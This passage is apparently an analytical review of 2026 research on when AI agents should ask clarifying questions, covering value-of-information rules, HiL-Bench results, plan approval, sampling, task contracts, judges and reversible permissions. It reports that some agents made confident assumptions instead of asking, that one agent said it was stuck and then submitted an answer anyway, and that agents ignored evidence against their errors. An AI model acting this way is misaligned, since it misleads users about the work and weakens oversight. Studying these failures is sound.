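| SWE-Bench Pro, goal | 21 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, input | 24 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
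| SWE-Bench Pro, constraint | 31 | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| TheAgentCompany, goal | 65 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.20 |

On MCP-Atlas, an agent that learned the goal 10% of the way through a task did almost as well as one that knew it from the start. By 30%, most of the benefit of learning the goal was gone, and by 70% all of it was. In one task, the user wanted data "in a format suitable for spreadsheet analysis", and without further information three models all chose JSON, a format meant for programs. When the message asking for CSV came at 10%, they produced the right file. When it came at 50%, two of the three had to discard several actions and start again, and at 90% all three had already finished in the wrong format.

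Gulati and colleagues conclude that information about inputs keeps its value until about halfway through a run. The SWE-Bench Pro results support this: agents scored 0.79 when they received the information at the halfway point and 0.63 when they never received it. On MCP-Atlas, information about inputs lost value more gradually than information about goals, but providing it 30% or 50% of the way through a run gave a gain of only about 3 percentage points, or one pair out of 28.

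Two claims in the abstract are stronger than the results support. The first is that information about the goal loses nearly all its value after 10% of the run. On MCP-Atlas, however, goal information given at 30% still provided about a quarter of the gain, and on SWE-Bench Pro, agents that learned the goal at 90% still did far better than those that never learned it. The second claim is that any kind of clarification after the midpoint leaves agents worse off than no clarification. On SWE-Bench Pro, however, late information about goals, inputs and constraints always helped. The clearest harm came from input information given at 90% on MCP-Atlas.

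The samples are also small. Of the 18 pairs behind the steep decline on MCP-Atlas, 14, 9, 8, 7 and 7 succeeded as the message came later, so the results at 30% and 50% differ by one pair. Several models attempted the same few tasks. On TheAgentCompany, information about the goal made no clear difference at any point, probably because agents failed 80% of those tasks even with the full request.

Agents with the full request took 6 to 20 actions on MCP-Atlas, so "10% of the run" means the first action or, in the longest tasks, the second. The experiment therefore can't show whether an agent on a 1,000-step task has 100 steps to learn the goal or only two.

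### When is a question worth asking?

A question costs the user time, so an agent should not ask about everything. Let m be the chance that the agent has misread the request, L the loss if nobody corrects it, a the chance that the answer to a question corrects it, and c the cost of the interruption. Acting immediately loses mL on average. Asking first costs c and still leaves an average loss of m(1 − a)L. Asking is therefore better when

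m × aL > c

In words, the agent should ask when the chance of a misreading times the loss avoided exceeds the cost of interrupting.

*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general version. Its agent uses a language model to list what the user might want, assign a probability to each possibility and simulate the answers to several questions. The value of a question is the expected improvement in the agent's best choice from having the answer. The agent asks the most valuable question as long as its value exceeds the penalty for asking. In 18 of 20 combinations of task and penalty, this did at least as well as the best hand-tuned alternatives, such as asking whenever confidence falls below a fixed level. A fixed level ignores the stakes. An agent that is 90% sure what the user wants should probably ask before deleting a database but not before choosing a font.

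In the customer database example, the time needed to undo a misreading depends on whether the agent archives accounts or permanently deletes them. Suppose the agent has a 10% chance of misreading the request, and answering a question takes the user five minutes but always corrects the misreading. If the agent does misread the request, every account change it makes is wrong, and the user notices only at the end. Restoring an archived account takes three seconds, but re-entering a permanently deleted one takes six minutes.

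| | Repair time after a misreading | Average loss without asking | Worth asking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 accounts, can only archive | 2 minutes | 12 seconds | No |
| 4,000 accounts, can only archive | 3 hours 20 minutes | 20 minutes | Yes |
| 40 accounts, can delete | 4 hours | 24 minutes | Yes |
| 4,000 accounts, can delete | 400 hours | 40 hours | Yes |

The request is equally ambiguous in all four cases. In the last case, asking the question would be worth the five minutes it takes even if the agent misread only one request in 4,800.

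A deadline expressed as a share of the run can mislead. With the same numbers, if the user's answer comes after 10% of the deletions, the shorter task needs 24 minutes of repairs and the longer one needs 40 hours. The agent should ask before the first action that is hard to undo, however long the rest of the run is.

If the user can easily correct the agent afterwards, a question may not be worth asking. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent called REVOIR that compares asking now with acting and being corrected later. On ambiguous factual questions, a version based on a small Llama model asked less when the simulated user could correct its answer, and it needed fewer clarifications overall, counting both questions and corrections. The other methods did not adapt this way. On simulated cooking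 tasks with hidden preferences, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences, while a model trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. Both tests used simulated users, who may be more patient and consistent than real ones.

The burden of a question also depends on how many other agents need the user's attention. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several agents that share one user and can also search old records for the answer. Each failed search makes it less likely that the records contain the answer. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the company has a written policy on old accounts, and that each search would find an existing policy half the time. The first search succeeds with probability 25%, the second (after one failure) with probability 17%, and the third (after two) with probability 10%. At some point, asking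 the user becomes better than searching again.

An agent with other work to do can benefit from asking sooner, because it can continue while it waits. It could test the connection to the archive, for example, since that doesn't depend on what "old" means. Wang, Liu and Wang developed a policy for several agents that accounts for how their questions delay one another. In 864 simulated cases, it reduced total costs by an average of 18% to 31% compared with three standard rules for when to ask.

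That model assumes that each agent knows what information it lacks. This assumption is the main weakness of any rule for asking, because the agent has to estimate m itself. An agent that has confidently misread a request will estimate m to be near zero, so under the rule it will not ask, whatever the stakes.

### Do agents know when to ask?

Gulati and colleagues also gave three models 100 runs each on incomplete tasks from TheAgentCompany, this time with a tool for asking questions. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. In the runs where they asked, GPT-5.2's first question came 43% of the way through on average and Claude's 50%, even though the prompt had warned that the task might lack critical information. That is late for a question about the goal. Gulati and colleagues call GPT-5.2 an "over-clarifier", which seems harsh because every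 task was missing a detail.

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tested the same ability on 300 software and database tasks. Each task has three to five gaps, where the instructions leave something out, allow several readings or contradict themselves. One database task, for example, asks for a count of "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". The agent can ask a simulated colleague for help, but the colleague answers only questions about the gaps.

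The benchmark measures two things about an agent's questions. Recall is the share of gaps that the agent asks about, and precision is the share of its questions that concern a gap. The combined score, Ask-F1, is

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An agent that uncovers 80% of the gaps by asking 50 questions, of which only 8% are relevant, scores 14.5%.

In April 2026, four leading models solved 75% to 89% of the tasks within three attempts when they had all the information, but 4% to 24% when they had to decide for themselves whether to ask for what was missing. The drop is steep partly because one unresolved missing detail is enough to fail a task. If an agent has an independent 60% chance of resolving each of four missing details, it resolves all four in only 13% of runs.

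On the database tasks, the models went wrong in different ways. GPT-5.3-Codex asked about only 14% of the gaps and usually made a confident assumption instead. Gemini 3.1 Pro asked about 59%, but nearly two-thirds of its questions were irrelevant. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, though it sometimes wrote that it was stuck and then submitted an answer anyway.

Newer models do much better. On 5 December 2026, Muse Wonder scored about 80% and Claude Fable 5.2 about 77% on Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* leaderboard. The comparison with April isn't exact, because Claude Opus 4.6's score also rose, from 24% to 38%, so the test setup may have changed. Still, models scoring above 75% must be finding and resolving all the gaps in most tasks. But the benchmark's prompt includes an instruction to ask a knowledgeable colleague, which makes the test easier than noticing an ambiguous word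 in an ordinary request.

Training can also improve how well agents ask questions. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a 32-billion-parameter model for relevant questions and penalised it for irrelevant ones, which improved both its questions and its success rate. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on software tasks, and vice versa.

The software around a model also affects whether it asks questions. In May, Trinh, Luu and colleagues ran several coding products on the same benchmark for *HiL-Dynamics* (2026). By default, the products rarely asked, sometimes because their own instructions discouraged questions once coding had begun. Stronger instructions to ask raised Codex's success rate from 7% to 53%, but Claude Code's only from 3% to 15%. Agents also respond to what they know about the user. Pu and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 benefited more from each question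 when its prompt described the user as a busy executive.

Requiring agents to ask all their questions at the start would miss many of the gaps. When Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a database task without letting it explore the database, the share of gaps it asked about fell from 61% to 11%. Many ambiguities appear only when the agent sees the data. "Old" may seem clear until the agent finds one column for the date an account closed and another for the date of its last order.

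This is compatible with the finding that information about the goal must arrive early, because the agent can explore first without changing anything. It can read the database, ask its questions and wait for the answers before deleting anything. By then it may have used more than 10% of its steps, but it won't have done anything that the answers would require it to undo.

### Restating the goal and approving the plan

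Before starting, the agent can state what it intends to do: "I will permanently delete all accounts with no activity in the past 12 months." The user can sometimes then catch a misreading that the agent wouldn't have asked about because it hadn't noticed any ambiguity. The statement takes a few seconds to read, and in this case it would show the user that the agent had misread both "old" and "remove".

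The restatement has to replace the ambiguous words with more definite ones. A user would approve "I will remove the old customer records" without learning how the agent had interpreted the request. Restating the goal does little about ordinary step errors, although it gives later checks a clear goal to compare the work with. Gulati and colleagues recommend that agents confirm the goal within the first few actions, and an agent can do this by restating the goal even when it is confident.

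Approving a plan is a stronger version of the same check. The plan might include the database query, the number of accounts it selects and the command for each account. A user who expected about 400 accounts and sees 9,000 has a good reason to stop the agent, even if they can't read the query. Approval can also catch some step errors before they take effect, such as a query with the wrong date column or with "months" instead of "years". It can't catch an error the agent makes while carrying out the plan, such as filing the 212th record under the wrong name.

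Longer plans take more effort to read, and people tend to check them less carefully. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which 36 people overseeing a coding agent were confident but missed hidden defects, because they ran general checks instead of looking for signs of particular mistakes. An approval request is probably more useful if it starts with the few choices that would change the outcome, such as "delete or archive?", than if it lists 60 commands in order.

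A plan can also go out of date while the agent is carrying it out. If the agent discovers halfway through that some inactive customers order every other year, it needs to check with the user again rather than treat the earlier approval as permission to continue.

### Reviewing an early sample

Some people spot a mistake more easily in an example than in a description, so an agent could show the user what it would do to ten accounts and wait for a reply.

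If a share d of the agent's selections are wrong, a random sample of b accounts includes at least one wrong selection with probability

1 − (1 − d)^b

Suppose a misreading makes 30% of the selected accounts wrong. The other 70% closed more than seven years ago, so they belong on both the user's list and the agent's. A sample of ten then has a 97% chance of including a wrong account. If independent step errors affect one account in a thousand, the same sample has only a 1% chance of including a wrong account. The sample can still catch a single step error that affects every selection, such as using "months" instead of "years".

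The agent has to sample accounts at random or choose ones that would expose disagreements between the two readings. If it works through the accounts from oldest to newest, the first ten may all have closed decades ago and be correct on either reading. Recently inactive accounts would be more revealing. The user should also see some of the accounts the agent left out, because a sample of selected accounts can't show which ones it wrongly excluded.

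Subtle misreadings need larger samples. If 2% of the selections are wrong, a sample of ten accounts has an 18% chance of including a wrong one, and a sample of 100 has an 87% chance. The user must also recognise the wrong selection, which may require looking up the customer.

### Task contracts and independent judges

A task contract is a written record of what the user wants, what the agent must leave alone, what it may do, and what would count as success. For the customer database, it might require that every account closed for more than seven years ends up in the archive, that all other accounts stay unchanged, and that the agent deletes nothing. The contract stays the same even if the agent changes its plan. This protects against drift from the original task, and against a manager agent passing a garbled version of the task to its team.

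A contract also helps with step errors because a program can check the run against it. For example, the total number of accounts in the live database and archive should be the same before and after the run. If the contract also requires each archived record to keep its customer number, a program can find the misfiled one.

The contract is hard to get right. If the agent writes it alone, it may write down its own misreading, and every later check will then enforce that misreading. The clarified requests that Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues used on OSWorld were close to ideal contracts, since their author had seen the grading script. A real contract needs the user's agreement, so it relies on the user's attention, just as a restated goal does.

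A judge is a separate model that reviews the work. If its input includes the user's original request, it can detect that the user wrote "remove" and the agent is deleting. It can't determine from those words alone which meaning the user intended, so it helps most by flagging the two plausible readings and sending the question to the user.

Wang and colleagues traced 95 failed runs back to their first fault and estimated which controls might have helped. For each run, they recorded every type of control that could have detected the fault and acted on the affected part of the system, then chose the most direct one. The table shows seven of the eleven types.

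| Control | Runs it would have reached | Runs where it was most direct |
|---|---|---|
| Independent judge | 74% | 11 |
| Task contract | 67% | 17 |
| Checking beliefs against the environment | 43% | 17 |
| Rule for stopping stalled runs | 40% | 14 |
| Recording the source of each fact | 38% | 20 |
| Human review | 33% | 0 |
| Saved states | 1% | 0 |

These percentages are a language model's judgements, based on reading each run, of what each control would have reached. Nobody reran the agents with the controls in place. A judge that could have seen the evidence might also have ignored it, as the agents in these runs often did.

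The percentages are also better evidence about step errors than about misreadings, since few of these faults are known to have been misreadings. The judge does best because most of the runs contained unused evidence against the original error. Such evidence is often missing when an agent misreads a request, because nothing in the database shows what the user meant by "old".

Saved states did badly partly because a saved copy can't detect an error. Wang and colleagues also asked whether returning the agent to its state just before the fault would have been enough if someone had noticed the fault. It would have been in 35 of the 95 runs. In another 56, the fault lay in the plan, the brief or the rule for when to stop, so the agent would probably have made the same mistake again. Similarly, returning to the start after a misreading brings back the deleted accounts, but the agent will delete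 them again unless the user also explains the request.

As with voting, safeguards work best together when they don't share a cause of failure. Wang and colleagues describe a study of automated payment approvals in which every reliable way of fooling the approvers used a source of evidence that the approvers shared. At the same level of safety, a rule that counted independent sources blocked 0.9% of correct payments, while the best rule that counted votes blocked 7.4%.

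### Limiting damage without correcting the misreading

Narrow permissions and reversible actions reduce the loss L but leave m unchanged. In the earlier example, removing the agent's permission to delete cuts the repair time for 40 accounts from four hours to two minutes, but the agent still archives the wrong accounts in one run out of ten. The damage is now too small to justify asking about in advance, though someone still has to notice and repair it.

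If the agent has to report obstacles, a ban on deletion can also reveal that it took "remove" to mean delete. But an agent that has misunderstood "old" can archive the wrong accounts without running into the ban, so the ban won't reveal that mistake.

Permissions can also expand as the user becomes more certain that the agent has understood. The agent might start with read-only access, gain permission to archive ten accounts once the user confirms the goal, and gain access to the rest after the user has reviewed those ten. The extra approvals make the most sense when a mistake would do serious harm. For a reversible job of 40 accounts, they would take longer than fixing the occasional misreading.

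Another approach is to delay an action's effects. The agent can queue 4,000 deletions or 200 emails, and the system releases them only after a check. Wang and colleagues note that this removes the need to undo anything, but it works only for effects that can wait. The check also has to compare the actions with what the user wants, because a program that confirms only that each deletion is valid will also release deletions the user didn't want.

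These measures also protect against ordinary step errors. A misfiled record is easy to move back, and a query with "months" instead of "years" does less harm if it can change only ten accounts. Saving state at regular intervals works well for crashes, but after a misreading the user needs a copy saved before the first action that depended on the misreading.

Undoing an action can itself go wrong, particularly if the agent doesn't know whether the action took effect. Wang and colleagues cite a benchmark, UndoBench, in which agents that simply retried after losing a confirmation repeated the action in 53% of trials. Repeating a payment loses more money, though repeating a deletion may have no effect. Some actions can't be undone, such as sending an email that a customer has already read.

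A reversible action also becomes permanent if the system erases its old copies. Suppose the database keeps deleted accounts for 30 days, and the agent deletes the accounts of customers who order every other year. The first complaint may come long after the copies are gone. The system therefore has to keep copies for longer than it takes someone to notice the misreading, which can take much longer than the run itself.
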